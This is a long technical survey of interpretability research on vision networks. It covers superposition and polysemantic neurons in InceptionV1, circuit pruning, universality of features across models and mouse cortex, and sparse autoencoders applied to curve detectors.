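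Elhage and colleagues found that the best arrangement changes abruptly as sparsity or importance varies, like a phase change in physics. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) found a similar division in another toy model. The most important features get a dimension of their own, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important are not represented. This fits the suggestion that cars share neurons in InceptionV1 because sharing leaves more neurons for dogs, which account for far more of its classes.

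The toy networks also gave features that always appear together perpendicular directions where possible, and put features that never appear together in opposite directions. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) use co-occurrence to measure interference. They multiply the overlap of two directions by how often both features are active and how strong they are when both are active. By this measure, a dog direction and a car direction that overlap a lot do not interfere if no position in the grid contains both features.

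These experiments prove that training can produce superposition, which earlier work had only suspected, but they don't show how much superposition InceptionV1 has. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which results would carry over to real networks, and thought the neat geometric shapes might partly be a quirk of their model.

### Other causes of mixed neurons

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features on perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, even though two dimensions are enough to represent both without interference. A change of axes would separate the features completely.

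A neuron may also acquire several meanings by chance. Before training, the weights are random, so one neuron may happen to respond slightly to two features. Training can strengthen both responses, even if the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* also considers whether noise during training favors storing features redundantly across neurons, but adopts superposition as its working hypothesis.

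According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. The car circuit makes it unlikely that the network failed to separate cars from dogs, but it doesn't rule out chance. The remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is rotation or chance, there may be no more features than neurons, and researchers could look for one new set of axes. If it is superposition, they need a method that can find more directions than there are neurons.

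### Extracting circuits automatically

Researchers chose the connections in the dog and car circuits by hand. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) asked what justifies that choice for the car detector. The published circuit leaves out all the car detector's other inputs and doesn't show how the wheel and window detectors work.

Hamblin and colleagues let an algorithm choose instead. It scores every kernel, the small grid of weights that connects one neuron to another, in all the layers before the target neuron. The score is the size of the kernel's attribution to the target neuron, again computed as activation times gradient. The algorithm then deletes the lowest-scoring kernels without retraining the rest. The researchers checked the result by comparing the target neuron's activations before and after the deletion, usually on 2,000 images.

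For one neuron in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, 13 of 12,864 kernels were enough to produce activations closely correlated with the original ones. The neuron's original feature visualization looked complicated, but the small circuit mainly detected a magenta dot right of center. Other neurons lost their original behavior much sooner as kernels were removed, so not every neuron can be explained by so few kernels.

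The method also let Hamblin and colleagues test whether polysemantic neurons respond to a hidden feature that their images share. In a version of AlexNet trained to have many weak connections, one neuron responded to terrier faces and to metal cylinders. The researchers extracted separate circuits from the terrier images and the cylinder images. Each circuit still preserved the response to its own category after it had largely lost the response to the other. The two circuits used the same kernels in the first layer but diverged after that. When the researchers split the images at random instead, the two circuits were nearly identical.

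This is better evidence against a shared cue than the look of a feature visualization. But separate circuits don't make a neuron polysemantic. The same researchers found that a detector for concentric circles used almost entirely different kernels for arcs at different angles, yet most people would say it has one meaning. People still have to judge whether a neuron's cases belong together.

In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) extended the method to all 1,000 of AlexNet's output classes. They scored each circuit by how well it could replace the full network in computing its class. The median circuit needed 5 percent of the connections to reach 85 percent of the full network's score. Some pairs of circuits shared less than 1 percent of their connections, and others more than 99 percent.

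Surprisingly, removing connections at first raised the scores. At its peak, the median circuit had 13.3 percent of the connections and 188 percent of the full network's score. Andrade and colleagues suspect that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes this inhibition. If so, their best-scoring circuits don't fully reproduce how the network works. For example, a dog-head circuit without the inhibition between the left-facing and right-facing pathways might recognize dogs very well, but it would leave out part of how InceptionV1 recognizes them.

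Automatic extraction of circuits is now fairly common. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) builds a graph for each class in several networks, including the convolutional network VGG-19, but its nodes are neurons in small added modules. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracts class circuits from vision transformers. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) uses class circuits to repair a network. Deleting weights had cut the network's accuracy on American alligators from 92 to 48 percent, and restoring the deleted weights in the alligator circuit brought it back to 92. These methods find which connections matter to a class but don't explain what the neurons in the circuit detect, so a polysemantic neuron is as hard to interpret as before.

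### Splitting a neuron

Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could "unfold" a network so that each polysemantic neuron became several pure ones, or train networks that don't form such neurons. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the unfolding approach. Its method collects the image patches that most excite a neuron and calculates how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to each response. It groups patches with similar contributions, then divides the neuron's incoming weights among new subunits, one for each group.

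Suppose a neuron has weights of 3 from whiskers, 4 from headlights and 2 from smooth surfaces. Cat patches excite it through whiskers and smooth surfaces, and car patches through headlights and smooth surfaces. The cat subunit gets the whisker weight, the car subunit gets the headlight weight, and they share the third:

| | Whiskers | Headlights | Smooth surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | 3 | 4 | 2 |
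| Cat subunit | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Car subunit | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The subunits always add up to the original neuron's value before its activation function, so the network's outputs stay the same. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, only approximate the original activations.

Bağcı and colleagues tested the method on DINOv2, a large vision transformer. The similarity score for the images that most activate a unit rose from 36.2 for the original neurons to 64.9 for the subunits, compared with 56.9 for the best competing method. The model's accuracy stayed at 84.3 percent, while some competing methods lowered it by up to 7 points. A panel of AI judges ranked the subunits second, behind a variant of matrix factorization that lowered accuracy by 6 points. The similarity scores and the judges' rankings are only indirect measures of whether a unit has a single meaning.

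The method treats each neuron separately, so subunits in different neurons can represent the same concept. Applied to the car circuit, it might find a small car subunit inside each of several dog detectors. That would make each detector easier to interpret, but someone would still have to recognize that these subunits form one car feature.

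## Whether the same features appear in other networks and in brains

Researchers found the circuits for curves, dog heads and cars in one network, InceptionV1. Whether those findings apply to other networks depends on universality, the hypothesis that similar features and circuits form in different models. Olah and colleagues suggested that if the hypothesis held in full, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for every new model. They would have to focus on a few socially important models if it was mostly false, and hope that these stopped changing every year.

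Universality can mean three things. Two networks may have the same features, such as curve detectors. They may also have the same circuits, building those detectors from the same earlier features with the same pattern of weights. Or they may have the same representation up to rotation, so that images close together in one network's activation space are also close together in the other's. The axes then point in different directions, so a neuron in one network need not have a counterpart in the other.

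### A feature nobody expected

Curve detectors are a fairly easy test of universality, because biologists had already found them in animals and most people would expect a vision system to have them. High-low frequency detectors are a harder test because they were unexpected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of these neurons in mixed3a, which respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other.

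Many of the photographs that activate these neurons show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the latticework of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. The neurons also fire for the text of a watermark and for the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, so they detect a change in texture whether or not an object ends there. The researchers also drew patterns with fine waves on one side and coarse waves on the other, and rotated them. Each neuron responded only within a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered the full circle, as the curve detectors do.

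This preference for one angle could have come from earlier neurons that already had it, but the weights showed a simpler construction. Every detector gets its strongest inputs from the same two groups of neurons in the previous layer, one for fine texture and one for smooth texture. Only the arrangement differs between detectors. If a detector looks for fine texture on the left, the fine-texture group excites it on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the smooth group does the reverse. In simplified form,

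activation = max(0, F_left − F_right + S_right − S_left)

where F and S are the strengths of the fine and smooth groups on each side. Fur on the left and a blurred lawn on the right give 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2. Fur on both sides gives 0, and so does blur on both sides. The mirror image gives −2, which the ReLU sets to zero.

The researchers applied non-negative matrix factorization to the weights to check that the two groups were real. It returned one direction for high frequencies and one for low, and tests with drawn patterns showed that orientation had little effect on either. There were exceptions, such as a neuron that already detects contrasts in texture but contributes to the circuit as if it simply detected fine texture. InceptionV1 also passes these connections through a narrow bottleneck, which may have made the two groups look unusually clean.

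A change from fine to smooth texture is a useful clue to where an object ends. Of the 20 neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. Their responses mostly don't depend on which side has the fine texture. For example, neuron 345, which detects vertical boundaries, responds to a texture change in either direction, and also to edges, color contrasts and the ends of lines. Later neurons also use the detectors with negative weights, which favor places where a surface continues without a break.

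### The same detectors in other classifiers

Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal. It consisted mainly of pictures of curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen a couple of low-level features in models trained to recognize places instead of objects, but they had not compared enough features and circuits across networks to be confident.

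*High-Low Frequency Detectors* added evidence that the same features appear in different networks. In AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, the detectors appeared between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the network, and each network's detectors covered the full circle of orientations. To compare the circuits, the researchers factorized the weights of AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and found the same fine and smooth components in the same nearly symmetric arrangement. Some of these networks have no bottleneck, so a bottleneck can't be the only reason for the clean result in InceptionV1.

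This is rare evidence for shared circuits, but it covers one small circuit near the input of convolutional networks trained on photographs. The article shows the matches mainly in pictures and doesn't report how often a network lacks the detectors.

Researchers making a larger comparison would need more evidence than correlated firing. Earlier studies had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but Olah and colleagues pointed out that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would also be highly correlated. For example, if the dog detector fires on 50 dogs among 1,000 image patches, and the fur detector fires on the same 50 dogs and on five fur rugs, the correlation between them is 0.95, even though only the fur detector fires on the rugs. To rule out such mismatches, researchers would have to study the feature separately in each network, as they did for curves,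 and then compare the weights over several layers.

### Neurons in the mouse visual cortex

Olah and colleagues thought the best evidence for universality might come from biology. If biologists found a feature in animals that was previously known only from artificial networks, that would be "extremely strong evidence". Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

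Six years later, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) described neurons with a similar preference in mice. They could not show a mouse every possible picture, so they built a model of its neurons and searched the model instead. On the first day, they recorded thousands of neurons under a microscope while awake mice saw 5,100 ImageNet photographs for half a second each. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's responses. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71, after a correction for noise.

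The team then used a form of feature visualization on the model. For each neuron, they made the image the model predicted would excite it most, plus 20 others that were as different from one another as possible but still had predicted responses of at least 85 percent of the maximum. On the second day, they showed these images to the same mice. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced 75 percent of the response to the best image, fairly close to the prediction. Ordinary photographs that were closer to the best image in pixel values produced much weaker responses.

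For many neurons, one part of the varied images always contained the same pattern, and a separate part contained a texture that could shift without weakening the response much. New images that the team built with this structure produced 86 percent of the response to the original varied images, while images that consisted entirely of shifting texture produced only 31 percent.

In about 77 percent of 1,200 neurons, the part with the shifting texture had the finer pattern, and in about 5 percent it had the coarser one. The team also filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with stripes, and used the model to find the crop that would excite each neuron most. For 99 percent of the neurons, this crop contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in the fineness of the stripes for 39 percent of neurons, only in their angle for 22 percent, and in both for 38 percent. Most simulated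 versions of the classic cells described by Hubel and Wiesel responded most strongly to uniform stripes. Andreas Tolias, a member of the team, explained in a University of Göttingen release that the classic cells respond to edges in brightness, while the newly described neurons respond to differences in texture or fineness.

Ding and colleagues point out the close parallel with high-low frequency detectors. The parallel is more convincing because they searched for any variation that a neuron tolerates, not for this feature in particular. But they did not design the study to test the prediction, and they drew the comparison only when discussing their results. At least one of them, Sophia Sanborn, already knew of the idea, since *Zoom In* thanks her for discussing possible links to neuroscience. The figures on fineness and boundaries also come from the model, not from recordings of the mice.

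The match is also loose, because the mouse neurons respond to a fixed pattern on one side and tolerate shifts on the other, while the detectors in InceptionV1 treat the two sides almost symmetrically. The study provides much stronger evidence for a shared feature than for a shared circuit. In 706 connected pairs of neurons from a separate dataset that maps the wiring of a mouse's visual cortex, the team found that the receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation than the sending one. They did not show that the neurons combine separate inputs for fine and smooth texture.

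### A Spider-Man neuron in CLIP

High-low frequency detectors belong to an early stage of vision. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported a resemblance to the brain at a much later stage. They found neurons in the image half of CLIP, the model trained to match pictures with captions, that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. One responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to an image of the word "spider". By contrast, a person detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

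In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues described human neurons of this kind. The best known responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the announcement of the CLIP study, compares CLIP's neurons to cells recorded with electrodes in the medial temporal lobes of people with epilepsy. Some of these cells respond to emotions, animals or famous people.

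In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, Goh and colleagues judged 76 percent to be interpretable and 18 percent to be polysemantic with interpretable parts. They could not interpret the other 6 percent. To study one neuron that responds to Donald Trump, they labeled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. More than 90 percent of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. It fired more weakly for his associates, such as Mike Pence.

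The researchers were wary of the term "concept neurons", which some neuroscientists use for the human cells, because it might lead people to read too much into the artificial ones. They thought of the CLIP neurons as closer to topics, which cover whatever tends to appear together. Topics are a natural result of training CLIP to match pictures with captions. The resemblance to human cells may therefore come from a similar need to connect sights with words. The comparison covers only the responses, not the circuits that produce them.

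Because the neurons respond to writing, words in a picture can change how CLIP classifies it. When the researchers put the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with 95.5 percent confidence. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found neurons that respond to the content of images even in a transformer trained only on text. Changing the activity of these neurons could remove a concept from the model's captions.

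CLIP also provides evidence against a strict form of universality. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that chance partly determines which people get their own neuron, although fame helps. Trump was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model. They found no neuron for San Francisco, even though CLIP often recognized photographs taken there. OpenAI suggested that the model might store the city as a direction or in some more complicated form. If so, comparing only individual neurons would miss it.

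### Matching neurons by the thousand

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) replaced hand-picked examples with an automatic search across eight vision models. Some were trained on class labels, some on captions and some on images alone. Three generate images instead of recognizing them. The researchers gave the recognition models images made by a generator and correlated the neurons' activations over all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches.

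The method typically found about 50 shared concepts for a given set of models and images. For the class "tench", these included the fish, the head, hand and shirt of the person holding it, and more general properties such as contours and shading. Neurons matched across models trained in very different ways, which is better evidence than matches among four similar classifiers would be. But the method relies on correlation, which can cause problems. In one picture that showed no tongue, matched neurons for a dog's tongue both fired where the tongue would normally be.

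Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, asked how the number of matches changes as models grow. They used a stricter rule, under which each neuron had to be the other's single closest match. In one experiment, they compared pairs of Pythia language models that had the same design and training data but different random starting points:

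| Neurons in each model | Matched neurons | Share matched |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

Untrained versions of these models had between 51 and 143 matches, so chance explains few of the matches in the larger models. Vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters showed the same trend. In both kinds of model, the number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the neurons therefore increases the number of matches by only about 40 to 60 percent, so the share of neurons with a match falls.

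Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model of superposition. They rank features by importance, so that the feature of rank r has importance w_r proportional to r^−β, with β greater than 1. Each feature gets an isolation score s_r, which is high if one neuron represents it with little interference from others. A network of N neurons has a limited total amount of isolation to distribute, and it does so to maximize

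Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that improving an already clean feature brings less and less benefit. At the best allocation, one more unit of isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any, so 1 + s_r is proportional to w_r. Some of the extra capacity in a larger network then goes to features that are already clean. The number of features above any fixed level of isolation grows only as N^(1/β), which for β = 1.5 means a power of about 0.67.

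If the explanation is right, the matched neurons should become purer in larger models and the others should stay mixed. To test this in vision models, the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether the 20 images that most activated each neuron showed a single coherent feature. The share of neurons that passed rose with model size for matched neurons and fell for the rest. An AI's judgment of 20 images is only a rough measure of purity, but a different measure based on output weights gave similar results for language models.

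These results count against a strong claim that different networks learn the same neurons. Between two large models with the same design and training data, only about one neuron in twenty has a counterpart, even though the matching rule sets no minimum correlation. The models may still share many more features, because one network could store a feature in a single neuron while another spreads it over several.

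### The same space with different axes

An invented example shows how two networks can have the same representation but no matching neurons. Network A has one neuron for stripes and one for fur. Network B stores the same information on axes turned by 45 degrees:

| Image patch | A: stripes | A: fur | B: neuron 1 | B: neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped shirt | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bear | 0 | 1 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
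| Tiger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance between any two patches is the same in both networks. But each neuron in B has a correlation of 0.7 or −0.7 with each neuron in A, so neither neuron in B clearly matches one in A.

Researchers can test whether networks learn similar representations by comparing whole layers instead of individual neurons. They can also stitch two networks together, connecting the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a small trained connection, and see whether the hybrid still works. Dravid and colleagues cite growing evidence from such studies that different networks learn similar representations. Some researchers suspect that large models are converging on one representation, whether they learn from text or images. But a high similarity score for a whole layer doesn't show which features the networks share or whether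 they compute them in the same way.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for the shared directions themselves. They trained one dictionary of concepts for three vision models: DINOv2, which learns without labels; SigLIP, which learns from images and captions; and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's classes. Each model has its own encoder, which translates activations into concepts, and its own decoder, which translates them back. At every training step, the method picks one model at random, converts its activations into a few active concepts, and uses these to rebuild the activations of all three. With A⁽ⁱ⁾ for the chosen model's activations, E⁽ⁱ⁾ for its encoder and D⁽ʲ⁾ for the decoder of model j, training minimizes

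Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − E⁽ⁱ⁾(A⁽ⁱ⁾) D⁽ʲ⁾‖

Each model has its own decoder, so the same concept can correspond to a different direction in each model, and the models' axes don't need to align. The shared concepts ranged from colors and simple shapes to object parts and whole objects. Concepts shared by all three models tended to be more important, which fits the finding that the most important features are the most likely to have matching neurons.

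This method still can't separate a fur detector from a dog detector if the two nearly always fire together, because either can then reconstruct the other well enough. Its training also favors concepts that work for all three models. Thasarathan and colleagues found some shared concepts that did not appear when they trained an autoencoder on each model separately. The joint training may have uncovered features that the separate autoencoders missed, or merged features that are only correlated. The bias toward shared concepts makes their evidence against universality more persuasive, because they found features specific to DINOv2 even with a method designed to find what the models have in common.

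## InceptionV1 re-examined with sparse autoencoders

Thasarathan and colleagues' shared dictionary is a version of the sparse autoencoder, which researchers developed on language models to deal with polysemantic neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to all six layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model. On an automatic test of interpretability, the directions it found scored higher than the alternatives in all but the final layers. A year later, Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1, where polysemantic neurons had blocked the original circuits work.

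The idea behind sparse autoencoders began with images. Fel and colleagues recount that Olshausen and Field trained a sparse code on natural photographs in 1996, and that it produced detectors for edges at particular orientations, like those in the primary visual cortex.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

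Here b is a constant vector, the directions dᵢ form the dictionary, and fᵢ(x) is the non-negative strength of feature i. For each x, nearly all the strengths should be zero. Non-negative matrix factorization also rebuilds activations from a set of directions, but the 2018 work on the puppy and kitten used only six directions. A sparse autoencoder usually has more directions than the layer has neurons, so it can represent features in superposition.

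The network has two parts. The encoder computes the strengths, and the decoder turns them back into an activation vector:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b

The columns of W_d are the directions. Training adjusts the weights of both parts, while the network under study stays fixed, to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. It is called an L1 penalty because it adds up the absolute values of the strengths. The expansion factor is the number of directions divided by the number of neurons. With a factor of 8, a group of 96 neurons gets 768 directions.

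An invented example shows how the penalty can split a neuron with two meanings. Neuron A fires for both cat faces and car fronts, neuron B only for cat faces, and neuron C only for car fronts. A cat face produces the activations (3, 4, 0) and a car front produces (3, 0, 4), so neuron A has the same value for both. One possible dictionary contains the axes of the three neurons. Another contains a cat direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a car direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8). Both reconstruct every patch exactly, but the penalty differs:

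| Patch | Strengths on the neuron axes | Sum | Strengths on cat and car | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 3, 4, 0 | 7 | 5, 0 | 5 |
| Car front | 3, 0, 4 | 7 | 0, 5 | 5 |
| Both | 6, 4, 4 | 14 | 5, 5 | 10 |

The cat and car directions give a lower loss, so training favors them. Each has a component along neuron A, and the encoder can distinguish them using the activations of neurons B and C.

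The penalty also makes feature strengths come out too low. When only the cat feature is active, the loss is (5 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 5 − λ/2 rather than 5. Features weaker than λ/2 disappear. The penalty can also merge features. If cats and cars nearly always appeared together, a single direction for the pair could represent (6, 4, 4) with a strength of about 8.2, while two separate directions would need a total of 10.

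In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) proposed using k-sparse, or TopK, autoencoders to control sparsity directly. These keep the k largest feature strengths and set the rest to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty. The researcher still has to choose k, and a patch of plain sky gets as many features as a crowded street. Gao and colleagues were also concerned about dead features, which never fire. In one dictionary of 34 million features for a language model, only 12 million ever fired.

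### New curve detectors

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers that Olah and colleagues had sorted into families of neurons. In the two mixed layers, each autoencoder covered only one of the four parallel branches, to save computation:

| Layer | Neurons covered | Expansion factor | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 4 | 768 |
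| mixed3a, 3×3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b, 5×5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 |

Gorton trained the autoencoders on activation vectors from ImageNet images, using ten positions in each image. Most positions, such as those in backgrounds, produce only small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. Each autoencoder trained on this data for about 500 passes, or 5 billion activation vectors in total. Gorton also had to correct the copy of InceptionV1 in Lucent, a software library for feature visualization, because errors in a normalization step had significantly changed the network's behavior.

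Gorton interpreted the features using feature visualization and photographs from ten levels of activation, to avoid relying only on the strongest responses. One feature in conv2d1 responds to brightness gradients. Neuron 44 contributes most to this feature, and Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorize it. The autoencoder split this neuron into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, color contrast and striped patterns. In mixed3b, it split a neuron for boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one.

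Curve detectors were the best test case because Cammarata, Goh and colleagues had already found gaps in the orientations that the ten known neurons cover (*Curve Detectors*, 2020). Gorton repeated their drawn-curve test on the new features. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps.

This is good evidence that the new features detect curves, but weaker evidence that the network uses them as separate detectors. A direction halfway between two neighboring curve neurons might respond to an intermediate orientation even if the network had no separate feature for it.

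### Splitting the double-curve neuron

Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves at two very different orientations, and Olah and colleagues had suspected it was polysemantic. In Gorton's dictionary, the three features most strongly connected to it were a detector for each orientation and one that still responded to both.

Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was an error of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while those of the two single-curve features increased. A larger penalty tends to shrink all activations, so the increases suggest that activity moved from the double-curve feature to the single-curve features.

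The experiment supports the split, but the result depends on λ. Choosing the dictionary that gives the cleanest curve detectors assumes that the network represents the two curves separately, which the experiment was meant to establish. Maximum activations also reflect only the strongest responses, so they give little information about how often each feature fires.

Gorton called the paper "a very early report" and presented examples that seemed representative, without trying to show this systematically. The paper does not estimate what share of the features are interpretable, or test whether InceptionV1 still classifies images correctly when the autoencoders' reconstructions replace its activations. It therefore shows that a dictionary can find features people had missed, but not how much of a layer those features explain.

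### Features across branches

Training on single branches seemed reasonable because of branch specialization, the tendency of related features to gather in the same branch. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that all 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in its 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The probability of this would be less than 1 in 10²⁰ if neurons were placed at random. In mixed3a, all nine neurons that distinguish black-and-white from color are in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons.

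Voss and colleagues suggested that specialization develops through feedback during training. If the first half of a branch happens to detect lines, the second half can easily build curves from them, which makes better line detectors in the first half more useful. Convolution size may also matter, since a larger window can cover more of a curve. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the 5×5 branches of mixed3a and mixed3b specialize in different things.

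A similar division exists between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. Voss and colleagues analyzed the weights between these layers and found that the main difference in how neurons connect was between color and black-and-white. Branches may therefore reinforce groups that would form anyway.

A later experiment, with a dictionary for all four branches of mixed3b, found that many features were spread across branches, not confined to the branch with the most useful window size as Gorton had assumed. Even the most specialized feature had only about 80 percent of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch, and some features had almost none there. The features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch tended to be curve detectors, as expected from the earlier work.

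According to Gorton, the correction does not invalidate the features found in single branches, but it means that other features remain hidden and that a direction from one branch may be only part of a feature. Specialization among neurons was a poor guide to the whole layer because Voss and colleagues had counted only neurons that people could already interpret.

### The later layers

Matthew Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* extended this work in 2025 to the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, where polysemantic neurons are common. Each dictionary covered a whole layer and had 16 directions per neuron, with 32 directions active at a time. Bozoukov used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder to reduce the number of dead features. Each autoencoder was trained on about a billion activation vectors, the ten largest from each image.

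In mixed4a, the features concentrated in the 5×5 branch responded to complex shapes, as Voss and colleagues had expected. In the next four layers, the features concentrated in that branch mostly responded to animals. Many features in mixed4b responded to animals in particular poses or on one side of the picture, while those in mixed4d and mixed4e were more specific to species. Color features in mixed4d tended to draw on one of that layer's 1×1 branches rather than the 5×5 branch.

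Bozoukov also traced a small circuit. Features in mixed4b for left-facing and right-facing animals both led to a feature in mixed4c for animals' faces, which led to features in mixed4d for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs. About 40 percent of the mixed4c feature came from the 5×5 branch, which has only 64 of the layer's 512 neurons. The convergence of left-facing and right-facing features resembles the dog-head circuit from 2020.

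The connections in this circuit are less certain than those in the curve circuit. The method removes the activation vector most related to a feature, finds the vector in the next layer that changes most, and looks for the feature closest to it. An activation vector usually contains many features, so a different feature in the removed vector may have caused the change. As in the earlier paper, the evidence consists of selected examples, without a full classification of the features.

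Research on InceptionV1's last block, mixed5b, is still preliminary. Bozoukov reports that Gorton, in a 2024 blog post, found interpretable features in the block's polysemantic neurons and a circuit connecting it to mixed5a. In a preliminary experiment, Gorton found that a small fraction of mixed5b's features were highly concentrated in the 5×5 branch, while most were more spread out. Activity in this layer leads directly to the class scores, so a reliable dictionary here would let researchers describe a classification in terms of features instead of neurons.

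### Many curve features or one continuous set

According to Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry*, researchers initially hoped that each dictionary direction would represent a single concept and that its strength would correspond to something like intensity or confidence. Curves fit this picture poorly because their orientation varies continuously, so another curve detector could always be added between any two.

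An autoencoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by adding detectors between existing ones. Suppose the activations for curves form a circle of radius 1 and the dictionary has n evenly spaced directions. A point halfway between two neighboring directions needs equal strengths from both, which add up to 1/cos(180°/n), while a direction of its own would need a strength of only 1.

| Directions | Angle between neighbors | Largest sum of strengths |
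|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.41 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.08 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 |

Four directions reconstruct every point exactly, so the others only reduce the penalty. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of directions. They call this tiling. A feature manifold is a continuous set, such as a circle or a curved surface.

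Tiling could waste much of a dictionary. If common continuous features keep taking up new directions, fewer are left for rare features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, only the most common feature was continuous, yet a dictionary with 100 million directions found just 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues also found evidence that tiling may be less of a problem in real networks. When their artificial data varied in strength as well as angle, adding directions stopped helping after about two per dimension, or four for a circle in two dimensions. They consider this data more realistic because real features also vary in strength.

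They then trained a dictionary of 7,680 directions on mixed3b. A meaningful fraction of the directions were nearly parallel to their closest neighbor, as expected from tiling. But these could also be duplicates, which an L1 penalty barely discourages because two identical directions at strength 2.5 each incur the same penalty as one at strength 5. Michaud and colleagues left open whether tiling is a serious problem in practice.

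Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish tiling from a more compact solution, in which a few directions span the whole continuous set and are all used to represent each point. They found that autoencoders often mix the two, with redundant features that cover overlapping parts of the set. This could help explain why dictionaries differ between training runs, since many tilings can describe the same set equally well.

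Fel and colleagues, who included Nick Cammarata from the original curve study, applied their blocks of directions to the curves of InceptionV1. They limited the number of active blocks rather than individual directions. A block's overall strength indicates that a concept is present, and the relative strengths of its directions indicate which variant, such as the orientation of a curve.

One 16-dimensional block responded to drawn curves at every orientation. Fel and colleagues split its response into waves that repeat once, twice, three times or more as the curve rotates through a full turn. The first three waves accounted for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variation, whereas a simple circle would contain only the first.

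The additional waves matter because they allow narrower detectors. In an invented example, one detector uses only the first wave, and another averages the first three:

| Difference from preferred orientation | First wave only | Average of three waves |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| 60° | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| 90° | 0.00 | −0.33 |

After a ReLU, the second detector responds only to a narrow range of orientations, but each detector is still a direction through the same continuous set. A network can therefore have a separate curve neuron and still represent orientation continuously.

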